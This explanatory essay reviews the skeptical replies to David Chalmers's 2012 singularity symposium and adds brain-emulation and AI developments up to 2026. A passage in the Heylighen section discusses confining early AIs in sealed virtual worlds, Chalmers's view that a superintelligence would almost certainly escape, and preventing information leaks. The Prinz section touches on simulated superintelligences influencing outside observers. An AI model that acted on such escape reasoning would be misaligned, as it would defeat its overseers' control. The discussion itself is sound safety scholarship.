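# The Skeptical Replies to David Chalmers's Singularity Paper (Journal of Consciousness Studies, 2012)

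## What did Chalmers argue, and who replied?

An intelligence explosion, which many writers call the singularity, is a hypothetical rapid rise to intelligence far beyond the human level, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, published a long article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* arguing that an intelligence explosion will happen within centuries unless something prevents it. In 2012 the journal published 26 commentaries on the article and a reply from Chalmers. Seven of the commentaries rejected the idea outright.

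The basic idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

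Academics mostly ignored Good's argument, and the discussion moved to internet forums, popular books and privately organised workshops. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, guessed that scholars had been put off because the idea seemed speculative. He responded by writing out Good's reasoning as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false and accept the consequences of denying it.

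Chalmers also distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a related idea, the "speed explosion". Suppose computers double in speed every two years and human-level machines take over designing them. The machines' first doubling takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Either explosion could happen without the other. Chalmers did not count a mind as more intelligent just because it was faster, and he used "singularity" only for the intelligence explosion.

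### The argument

Chalmers gave each of his three premises a name. In slightly simplified wording, they run:

1. *Equivalence.* Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. *Extension.* Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. *Amplification.* Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. *Conclusion.* So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

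Chalmers uses "AI" more narrowly than most people do, to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, so a chess program does not qualify. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers the sum of the steps, which is still within centuries, loosely understood. Chalmers deliberately kept these timescales loose so that a cautious person could accept the argument. Good had expected his machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil was predicting human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers's own forecast was also bolder than his premises, with better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100. When a commentator points out how far off AI looks, or how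 complicated the brain is, Chalmers usually replies that his argument allows for centuries.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motives: people might ban the research, or an AI+ might decide that building its own successor is a bad idea. Chalmers thought motives were the more likely obstacle. He did not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because then his conclusion that a singularity will happen unless there are defeaters would be almost trivially true. Even so, his argument is mainly about what intelligent systems will be able to do, and whether they do it depends on the defeaters.

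Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. One relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning that it consists of law-governed parts interacting in law-governed ways, that people will eventually be able to emulate this machine, and that the emulation will be an AI. Several commentators dispute that the brain is a machine or that people will be able to emulate it.

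Chalmers also supports the premise with an argument from evolution. Blind variation and selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Two of the commentators, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examined the worry that intelligence might have needed extraordinary luck to evolve. Any creature able to ask about this must live on a planet where intelligence did evolve, so the fact that it evolved here is weaker evidence than it seems. Shulman and Bostrom thought the evolutionary argument could withstand this objection. But Chalmers lost some confidence in it, and his 2012 reply, also titled *The Singularity*, gives it a secondary role and relies mainly on emulation to support the premise.

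The extension premise depends on an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because it produces human-level intelligence but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the route to AI that Chalmers trusts most, is not extendible by itself either, because a more faithful copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. He suggests that emulated brains, running fast or in large groups, would help to find an extendible method. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible to him, since engineers nearly always find ways to improve a program or a learning algorithm once it works.

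The amplification step comes from Good and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If that holds, a machine somewhat more intelligent than its makers can build a successor that improves on it by as much, and enough repetitions produce AI++. If the gains shrink with each generation, the process may not reach AI++.

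### Why behaviour is the measure

The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared across people, mice and machines. Chalmers measures it wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or is disposed to produce. He had in mind objections like those of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who had argued that a machine could duplicate everything a person does and still have no mind, because it would lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees with them, but he did not want his argument to depend on that dispute, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had any inner life.

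Because of this stipulation, critics who say that a machine would lack real understanding also have to show that the lack would affect what the machine can do.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a different worry about measurement: any measure humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that a human-centred measure at least tracks something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. That reply seems right, though limited. Chalmers's 2010 article also gives a fallback version of the argument, which replaces "intelligence" with a specific capacity, such as programming ability, that systems could use to build successors with more of the same capacity.

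### The symposium

Chalmers had been thinking about the singularity since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York prompted him to work the idea out properly, and he later gave the talk at several other places, including the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. Uziel Awret (2012) recalls in his *Introduction* to the first issue that he and Chalmers agreed at one of the conference's closing parties that the talk would suit a special edition of the journal. Awret became its guest editor and sought responses from philosophers, AI researchers, futurists, biologists and science fiction writers, taking both invited and submitted pieces.

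The commentaries filled two double issues. The journal's publisher, Imprint Academic, lists thirteen in the first. The other thirteen came out later in 2012, in the same volume as Chalmers's reply. Many are short, which helps explain why some objections are only sketched. The target article runs to 59 pages, while the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield answered it in seven and the AI researcher Drew McDermott in six.

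Imprint Academic published the whole exchange as a book, Awret's *The Singularity*, in 2016. In his review, *AI vs IQ*, Stephen Cave described himself as a former skeptic whose doubts had come largely from the quasi-religious awe around the subject. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2017), the online book column of the programmer John Walker, called the collection uneven and complained that philosophers were debating matters that experiment would settle.

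Chalmers opened his reply with a rough count of the articles' positions. About four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely: those by Kurzweil, the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the physicist Frank Tipler. About eleven others leaned that way or discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly skeptical, playing down the idea without quite saying that it will not happen. Seven were thoroughly skeptical. Chalmers did not classify the 26th article, which the philosopher Richard Brown wrote about consciousness.

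The seven are:

- Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher
- Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher
- Susan Greenfield, the neuroscientist
- Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things
- Drew McDermott, the AI researcher
- Chris Nunn, a psychiatrist
- Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist

By Chalmers's reckoning, only about twelve of the 26 articles were mainly about whether a singularity, or AI itself, will happen. The others covered safety, personal identity, theology and other matters. All seven skeptics are among those twelve, so they make up roughly seven in twelve on that question, compared with seven in 26 overall. Awret chose the contributors partly by invitation, so neither fraction is good evidence of what experts in general believed in 2012.

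Chalmers wrote that three of the skeptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, engaged his arguments in detail, while Aleksander, Greenfield, Heylighen and Nunn expressed their skepticism "without really engaging these arguments". He was judging replies to his own paper, and Awret read some of the same pieces more generously. In his introduction, Awret presents Greenfield as arguing against two steps of the emulation argument, that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it. Heylighen seems to reject the same two steps. Awret lists Aleksander under the amplification premise, as someone who expects diminishing returns in design. The two readings are partly compatible, because a commentator can make a claim that would refute a premise if it were true without addressing Chalmers's reasons for the premise.

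The mild skeptics were Dennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Jesse Prinz. In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) treats the target article as a kind of detective story, and Chalmers took him to mean that its real subject was consciousness. Hanson made the unusual objection that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting. He argued that average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and cultures grow more capable too, so humanity should reach AI++ levels in the ordinary course of things. Chalmers replied that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, enough to reach AI+ at best. Cultural and economic growth might do more, but he saw no sign that it could produce a difference as large as that between mouse and human in that time.

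### A catastrophe first, or something more urgent

Prinz grants Chalmers nearly everything, then builds an objection on Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligence is likely, then somewhere there are probably beings with the computing power to simulate whole worlds, minds included, and they may run a great many of these simulations. Simulated minds would then far outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Prinz adds that our simulators would not want a rival superintelligence growing inside their machines, so they can be expected to destroy us before we reach AI++. On this view, the singularity has probably already happened to someone else, and ours will never arrive.

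Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but doubts that the simulators would bother to shut a simulation down. Scientists today run simulations in bulk and look at the statistics afterwards. Superintelligent beings might likewise run millions of universes at once, with nobody watching any particular one. A simulated superintelligence is most dangerous when it can influence an observer on the outside, so an unwatched simulation poses little threat, and the simulators may have further safeguards against leaks.

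Neither man has any evidence about how superintelligent beings behave, so both are guessing here. Prinz also mentions more ordinary ways for humanity to end first, such as disease, environmental destruction and weapons. Chalmers replies "perhaps so, perhaps not" and falls back on his qualifier. He only ever claimed that there will be superintelligence absent defeaters, and a catastrophe is a defeater. This reply can't be faulted logically, but the qualifier is so broad that a reader could accept all three premises and still think the chance of a singularity is tiny.

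McDermott and Dennett were impatient with the topic because they thought other problems deserved more attention. McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers considered this a fallacy almost too obvious to point out, since a topic can be important even if another matters more. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, it is a good idea for at least a hundred people to be thinking hard about it now. That leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. Thinking about the singularity might turn out to be useless, but nobody can judge that without doing a fair amount of it first.

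The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate, and the figure of a hundred people is a round number. Still, it is hard to see how McDermott or Dennett could object to so modest a request. The objection is stronger against public alarm than against a hundred specialists, and Dennett later used it that way. In *The Singularity*, an essay for the website Edge, Dennett (2015) compared the idea to an urban legend and said that the alarm distracts people from a nearer danger. Doctors, for example, will rightly come to rely on diagnostic programs that outperform them, since each such step makes sense on its own. The danger is that human skills will decline and people will give "basically clueless machines" authority beyond their competence. The public's capacity for worry may be limited, and Chalmers's division of labour does not address that problem.

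By 2019 Dennett and Chalmers agreed more about what is possible but still disagreed about what will happen. In the public debate that John Brockman (2019) published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Dennett agreed that conscious AI is possible in principle, but compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which people could build but never will because it would be foolish and cost too much. In the terms of Chalmers's 2010 article, he expected a motivational defeater. He said we should build intelligent tools and keep the decisions for ourselves. Chalmers called this a beautiful vision but doubted that it was realistic. He argued that armies, stock traders and technology companies would have strong incentives to let their systems act without waiting for a human, and pointed out that carmakers had already begun to turn navigation software that advises the driver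 into software that steers.

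## Does intelligence need a living brain, a body or a culture?

Four of the seven thorough skeptics thought Chalmers had given too little weight to what human intelligence depends on. Susan Greenfield pointed to the living brain, Arkady Plotnitsky to the complexity of brains and of evolution, Chris Nunn to context and culture, and Francis Heylighen to the body and its surroundings. This report relies on summaries by Awret and Chalmers for the first three arguments. They give each only a few lines, so the original commentaries may be more persuasive than they look here.

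### The adapting brain

In her abstract, Greenfield offers some "reality checks" on Chalmers's philosophical arguments. In *The Brain as a Computer*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, Greenfield (1997) had described a growing "temptation" to look to ever more powerful computers to understand consciousness. In her 2012 commentary she goes further and, according to Awret, denies that the brain is computational at all.

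Chalmers had asked readers to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial copies that do the same job, until no biology remains. Greenfield agreed that this is conceivable but thought it "meaningless and unhelpful" as a guide to real brains. Neurons keep adapting to new situations, a property neuroscientists call plasticity, so a copy of what a neuron does today may later be wrong.

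Chalmers replied that a simulation can include how neurons adapt. Greenfield had pointed out that this would require simulating all the chemical machinery that makes neurons plastic. Chalmers accepted that, but called the extra detail a difference in degree, not in kind. Such a simulation might be out of reach in the near term, but he saw little reason to think it would remain so for centuries.

Chalmers seems to be right that a brain could be emulated in principle. "The brain is not computational" could mean that the brain doesn't work like a digital computer, but neither does the weather, and people simulate that on computers every day. Or it could mean that brains do something no computer could even approximate. Only the second claim would defeat the emulation argument, and plasticity is no evidence for it, since a program can change its own connections according to a rule. Plasticity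 does affect how much work an emulation would take.

Greenfield also held that machines would lack understanding, and that consciousness is crucial for understanding, values and wisdom. Chalmers answered that his argument does not equate intelligence with processing information. Anyone who equates intelligence with understanding can put "understanding" into each premise, and the same reasons will support the premises. If people can emulate a brain, they can emulate one that understands. Greenfield could still say that an emulation would only behave as if it understood, but Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so that would be enough for him.

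Current defenders of the idea that life matters tend to defend it for consciousness rather than intelligence. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories and would become more plausible as AI became more like a brain or a living thing. Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as separate matters, so his view, even if entirely right, would not count against Chalmers's three premises.

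### Too complex to copy

Plotnitsky objected that brains might be too complex to emulate within the time Chalmers allows. According to Awret, Plotnitsky held that people cannot simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers reports a version of the objection in which making an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe from the beginning.

Chalmers's argument doesn't require an exact copy of a brain. An emulation only has to match the important parts of the brain to within the ordinary background noise, so that it does something the person might have done, even if not exactly what they would have done. This is a good reply because brains work despite a good deal of random fluctuation, so detail finer than that fluctuation can hardly be what makes them intelligent.

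Plotnitsky raised the same worry about evolution, and Chalmers was less sure of his reply. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than the brain they produced. People would not need to replay that history, since any process that produces an intelligent system would do, but perhaps every such process needs more complexity than people can supply. Chalmers said that this would surprise him but that he had no knockdown argument against it.

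For emulation he offered a rough timetable:

- By 2100, good simulations of individual cells, their connections and their plasticity.
- A second century, for whatever else inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout matters to intelligent behaviour.
- A third century, for the body and its dealings with the environment.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2008 report that emulation might take only decades. Chalmers doubted that, which is partly why he allowed for centuries. He called his own figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and not science, but the first is definite enough to compare with what has happened since.

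### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues divide brain emulation into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and running a model built from that data, preferably in a body. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

Mapping is the most advanced part. Researchers cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them under an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. They have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for a small worm and several adult fruit flies. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

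The newest of these maps came out in September 2026. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced that Google, the Janelia research campus in Virginia and other partners had mapped a male fly's brain and central nervous system. A Chinese news report, *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (新智元, 2026), says the map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years, with 44 person-years of checking by hand. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. At the same rate, the checking alone would take more than 20 million person-years, so software will have to do nearly all of it.

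The recording of neural activity lags well behind. Researchers can capture about a hundred times more activity than in 2008, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method yet follows more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once while catching every individual signal. This matters because a wiring diagram alone does not determine how the neurons behave, and nobody can yet infer their behavior from it reliably. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues say a central unresolved question is which biological details an emulation needs, which is much the same question Greenfield had asked.

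Greenfield's objection applies directly to the best-known attempt so far. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly walking and grooming itself in a virtual world, with a model of 139,255 neurons driving the body. *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a blog post about the demonstration by the company Nexithon Technologies, explains that the fly cannot form a memory because the model has no rules for plasticity. The model's neurons are fixed components, which Greenfield said real neurons are not.

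A realistic gait is poor evidence that a model has captured how an animal's brain works. In a deliberately absurd experiment described in *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected the wiring diagram of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated body walked very much like a fly. Since a worm's brain contains nothing about walking on six legs, the trained network must have supplied the skill.

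The September map also started a trend of videos showing virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined how they worked and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly playing Beat Saber had learned a single track of the game and made little use of what it saw.

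None of this refutes Chalmers, whose timetable allows until 2100 for the first stage. But he thought modeling cells, with their connections and plasticity, was the part closest to being achieved. A well-known model of an animal as small as a fly still lacks the plasticity. Anyone who accepts his first premise because of emulation is still relying on a forecast. Tuthill's experiment is also awkward for the skeptics, because training produced good walking without a faithful copy of a fly's brain. If training can also produce intelligence without copying a brain, the difficulty of copying brains won't prevent AI.

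### Context, bodies and the Global Brain

Nunn's commentary, *More Splodge than Singularity?*, bases its objection on the brain's surroundings. Awret summarises him as saying that information is contextual by nature, which complicates any attempt to define intelligence. A raised hand, for example, is a request to speak in a classroom but a bid at an auction. Chalmers took Nunn to mean that AI would lack culture, and gave him and Heylighen the same answer, that if culture and embodiment are crucial to intelligence, then "AI can simply build them in". Engineers can give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or they can emulate the brain along with its physical and cultural environment. Emulating the environment takes more computing power but doesn't change the argument.

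Heylighen had given this possibility more thought than the reply suggests. His title, *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, refers to an old thought experiment in which a computer feeds signals to a brain kept alive in a jar. He argues from embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. On this view, intelligence is a continuing exchange between an organism and the world. Someone carrying a full cup across a room takes a step, sees the liquid tilt and corrects for it, rather than calculating the whole walk in advance. Much of what looks like cleverness consists of such corrections, so a brain cut off from the world would lose part of its intelligence, however fast it ran.

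Heylighen thought that the obvious response, giving the machine eyes and hands, would be very hard to carry out. Evolution has refined human senses over hundreds of millions of years, and he did not believe that engineers could successfully simulate them. The machine would also need values. There is far more to notice in the world than any mind can process, and animals cope because hunger, fear and curiosity direct their attention to what matters. A system without such drives would have no reason to follow up one fact and ignore the rest.

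So Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to come instead from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the Global Brain. The idea is appealing because people supply the eyes, hands and values and machines add memory and speed, so nobody has to build a body from scratch.

Heylighen is an odd sort of skeptic because he expects a singularity, though in a network of people and machines rather than inside a computer. Chalmers still counts him among the seven wholehearted skeptics. Yet in a footnote to the same reply, Chalmers says he changed "machines" to "systems" in his definition so that an intelligence explosion could take place in enhanced humans. It is not obvious why that definition should exclude a network of humans. Awret also notices the overlap between the two views. The 2010 article's routes to greater intelligence include brains whose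 rapidly improving surroundings become part of the mind, an idea Chalmers had developed years before with the philosopher Andy Clark.

Heylighen's main target was also a proposal that Chalmers's argument does not require. In 2010 Chalmers recommended creating the first AIs in virtual worlds and watching them there before giving them access to ours. He meant this as a safety measure, though an imperfect one, because he thought a superintelligence would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. Heylighen replied that an AI confined this way would be much less capable. If Heylighen is right, the safety measure has a serious drawback, but all three premises of Chalmers's argument could still be true.

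Chalmers's reply misses a conflict between giving an AI human culture and confining it safely to a virtual world. He said the confinement has no hope of working unless people also stop information from leaking in. They should not talk to the AI or tell it about us, because a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model much of our psychology. Developers who follow this advice will have trouble building human culture into the system. A made-up culture of other AIs might do, but those AIs would have to invent everything that people could have taught them. Chalmers also suggested giving the virtual world a simple physics to save computing power, but Heylighen thought a simple world would produce a simple mind.

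Chalmers's reply, "build them in", answers the objection in principle, because an AI can have a body if it needs one. But Heylighen also claimed that good enough senses and limbs are extremely hard to engineer, and saying they can "simply" be built in doesn't address that. Chalmers's actual answer is the third century in his timetable, which is a guess. He is equally brief about values. He found it intriguing that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion, but replied that Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, which an AI can have. That reply works only if somebody can provide such an environment.

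### A mind made from text

Heylighen wrote of stand-alone AI that "we see little or no spectacular progress", but that no longer holds. Today's leading models learned mainly from human writing, without a childhood or a need to eat. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*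 (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's recollection that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

This is strong evidence against the view that high intelligence requires a body. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than a century and a half, and by Alpöge's own account a system without limbs outpaced its human guide in the final stage of the work. A defender of Heylighen could fairly answer that mathematics is the subject where a body should matter least, and the proof is no evidence that Claude could carry a full cup across a room. Heylighen's claim about engineering senses and limbs still stands, because language models bypassed that problem without solving it, but they disprove the idea that it had to be solved first.

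Some of the exchange with the world also remains. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step, so a model working with one can try something, see the result and correct itself. This environment only checks formal proofs, but in mathematics that seems to be enough.

Heylighen's argument about culture holds up better. He pointed out that IBM's Watson, the question-answering program that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, got its knowledge from millions of people who had written it down. That remains true of today's models, on a much larger scale. Claude learned number theory from what people had written, rather than working it out from nothing in a sealed virtual world. Those people had also decided, long before Claude existed, that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. In that case, at least, human culture played the role that Heylighen assigned to values.

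Chalmers can accept all of this, since he said that culture could be built into AI systems, and it has been. In 2010 he also thought it entirely possible that AI not based on human brains would reach the goal before brain emulation did, and slow progress in emulating the fly brain makes that look more likely now. But developers built in culture by giving their systems enormous amounts of human text, which is close to the opposite of the sealed world he recommended.

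## Can people or machines design something more intelligent than themselves?

Igor Aleksander and Selmer Bringsjord doubted that the chain of designers in Chalmers's argument could start. Aleksander thought people understand their own minds too poorly to build a machine that designs as well as they do. Bringsjord thought the mathematics of computation made the chain impossible.

### How far off AI looked

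Aleksander first argues that anyone who knows existing AI can see that human-level AI is a long way off. Chalmers gave his usual reply, that his premise allows centuries for it to arrive.

Chalmers's expectations were fairly similar to Aleksander's. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He distrusted other forecasters' extrapolations from the growing speed of computers because he thought the bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

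Chalmers now gives a rather different account. In *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Why Is This Happening?, he dates the current boom to 2012, the year of the symposium. Geoffrey Hinton and two students had built a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples, and it classified images better than any earlier system. Its basic architecture was similar to ones researchers had used for some time, and the big difference was computing power. So an important part of the software already existed in 2010, though the performance of AI at the time gave little sign of it. Researchers have improved the algorithms a great deal since then, so Chalmers wasn't entirely wrong about software. But Aleksander's method of judging how far away human-level AI is from what AI can do now would have misled almost anyone who tried it in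 2012.

Chalmers was slow to shorten his forecast. In his 2019 debate with Dennett, which Brockman published, he said machines would not reach general human intelligence in the next twenty years. Asked, in effect, about the rest of the century, he said "maybe", which sounds, if anything, less confident than the better-than-even odds he gave in 2010. He also ruled out superintelligence within fifty years.

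By 2026 Chalmers was saying that AI had advanced much faster than he and many others expected, and that people were seriously asking whether human-level AI could arrive within five years. He thought existing systems were already at least as good as an average human at mathematics, coding, writing and even philosophy, though perhaps not as good as the best humans. His 2010 definition of AI requires only the intelligence of an average human, so this comes close to saying that the first premise of his argument has come true. He did not say that it had, and he gave no new date.

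According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Chalmers suggested in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) "a credence of 25% or more" that successors to today's language models would be conscious within a decade, and warned readers not to take the exact figures too seriously. A machine might reach human-level intelligence without being conscious, or the reverse, so this estimate can't serve as an updated forecast of AI.

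### Designing without understanding

Aleksander also argued that an intelligence explosion needs a machine that can design machines. Engineers have automated particular kinds of design, such as arranging the circuits on a chip, because they can write down what makes one arrangement better than another, but nobody has analysed how people design things in general. Aleksander therefore held that building something more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of human thought. In the title of his commentary, he compares the project to the philosopher's stone, which alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. Awret summarises him as saying that people will not, in the foreseeable future, be able to design machines that design machines as well as people do.

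Chalmers doubted that builders need so much knowledge. Brute-force emulation could reproduce a brain without much theory, and researchers could develop the theory afterwards, since an emulation would be easy to experiment on. Artificial evolution and machine learning might also produce intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one. Horse breeders worked in a similar way for centuries, choosing horses that won races without having a theory of muscle.

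Emulation is the weaker half of this reply, and machine learning has done far better. Copying a brain requires knowing which of its details matter, which nobody knows yet.

When Chalmers was a graduate student in the early 1990s, most AI researchers still favoured the symbolic approach, in which programmers write knowledge into the system as explicit statements and rules. Aleksander's requirement makes good sense for such systems, because programmers can't write in how designers think unless someone can explain it.

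Developers can train a neural network to solve mathematics problems without explaining how a mathematician thinks. They write a learning procedure and give it a network with a huge number of adjustable settings. The network makes a prediction, the procedure adjusts the settings to make a better prediction more likely, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. A basic language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers then reward the model for helpful answers and, more recently, for correct solutions to problems in mathematics and coding. The developers don't have complete self-knowledge, and they don't fully understand the model they end up with.

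In 2019 Chalmers's favourite example was the AlphaZero family of game-playing programs, which taught themselves Go from scratch, in a way that looked nothing like human learning, and surpassed human players. Their makers could not have played Go at that level. Designers can therefore make something more capable than they are, at least in single skills. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is a much more impressive example.

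I think that refutes Aleksander's claim that a complete psychology is required, but it leaves open his conclusion about machine designers, because a program can play Go brilliantly without being able to help build the next program.

### Turing machines and super-Turing machines

Bringsjord tried to show in his commentary *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* that the chain of designers fails however clever the engineers are. His argument depends on the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed list of rules. A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can.

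Some well-defined problems are nevertheless beyond every Turing machine. The best known is the halting problem, which asks for a method that can tell, for any program whatever, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Mathematicians can describe imaginary "super-Turing" machines that would solve it, though nobody has built one. In outline, Bringsjord's main argument runs:

1. Ordinary AI is at the Turing level.
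2. A system at the Turing level can never create a super-Turing system.
3. AI++ would have to be a super-Turing system.
4. So a sequence of designs that starts from ordinary AI can never reach AI++, and one of Chalmers's premises must be false.

Step 2 has a mathematical basis. If a Turing machine could write an ordinary program that solved the halting problem, then a Turing machine could write and run that program, and so solve the halting problem itself, which is impossible.

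Bringsjord's secondary argument was that humans are already super-Turing. If they are, and AI can never rise above the Turing level, then AI will never even match us, and the equivalence premise is false.

Chalmers began by replying to step 3, pointing out that computational class does not measure intelligence. If humans are at the Turing level, then so are mice, apes and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of that level, so there may be plenty of room for AI+ and AI++ above us. Similarly, a 1980s home computer with enough memory could in principle compute anything that a modern data centre can, but the data centre is more capable.

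This is the best of Chalmers's four replies because in it he concedes all of Bringsjord's mathematics and relies on no speculative physics. A machine that outthought every living scientist would be superintelligent in any ordinary sense, even if it could not solve the halting problem. There is now some direct evidence for this reply too. Claude runs on ordinary chips, so all its work on the Riemann hypothesis was at the Turing level, yet the mathematician guiding it said that it had outpaced him. In mathematics, at least, machines at the Turing level do not seem to be limited to human ability.

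Chalmers next questioned step 2. The mathematics covers only what a machine can create from its own internal resources plus digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains super-Turing processes, an AI might learn to manipulate them, using ordinary instructions to set off processes that assemble a super-Turing machine.

Chalmers then turned to the claim that humans are super-Turing, for which Bringsjord's commentary offered no argument. Elsewhere Bringsjord had appealed to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had used the theorem to argue that people are more than machines, because they can see that such a statement is true even though the rules cannot prove it. Chalmers thinks such arguments fail. A common objection is that a person can see the statement is true only by knowing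 that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules govern their own thinking.

Finally, Chalmers argued that even if humans are super-Turing, AI could be too. Brains are natural systems, so their special powers would have to come from natural processes, which engineers might also use. He had made a similar point in 2010 about the physicist Roger Penrose, who believes the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. The singularity argument does not require an AI to be a computer in the ordinary sense.

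That saves the premise in principle, but Bringsjord's view of humans would still be a serious problem for Chalmers's timetable if there were good evidence for it. If human-level intelligence required a super-Turing process, AI on ordinary chips could never reach it. Nobody has identified such a process in the brain or anywhere else, so finding the right one and learning to build with it might take longer than a few centuries.

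### A matter of faith?

Bringsjord made a broader complaint in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a companion paper with Alexander Bringsjord. They consider beliefs about "weighty" things that nobody has yet seen, and allow three possible bases for holding them. A rationalist relies on deductive proofs or arguments, and an empiricist on direct perception. A fideist believes without evidence, or even against it. The Bringsjords say that the arguments for a singularity fail and that nobody has perceived one, so people who believe in it must be fideists. They think fideism might be acceptable in religion, but not in science or engineering.

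The scheme leaves out most of the ways people sensibly form beliefs about the future. Many epidemiologists expect another pandemic this century. They can't prove it will happen and haven't observed it, but they know how often pandemics have happened before and what causes them, so their expectation isn't blind faith. A forecast of superintelligence rests on much thinner evidence and could easily be overconfident. That is a fair criticism, but it is different from calling the forecast blind faith.

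The Bringsjords cited one observation of their own against the singularity, that "a sharp toddler of today makes a mockery of any computing machine" that tries to converse. This was reasonable at the time. Chalmers said on the podcast that judges in five-minute conversations took one recent model to be the human 74% of the time. The judges were ordinary people from the internet, and he expected that an expert with two hours would still notice differences. Even so, anyone who counted machines' poor conversation as evidence against a singularity should count their present fluency as some evidence for one.

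### What to measure

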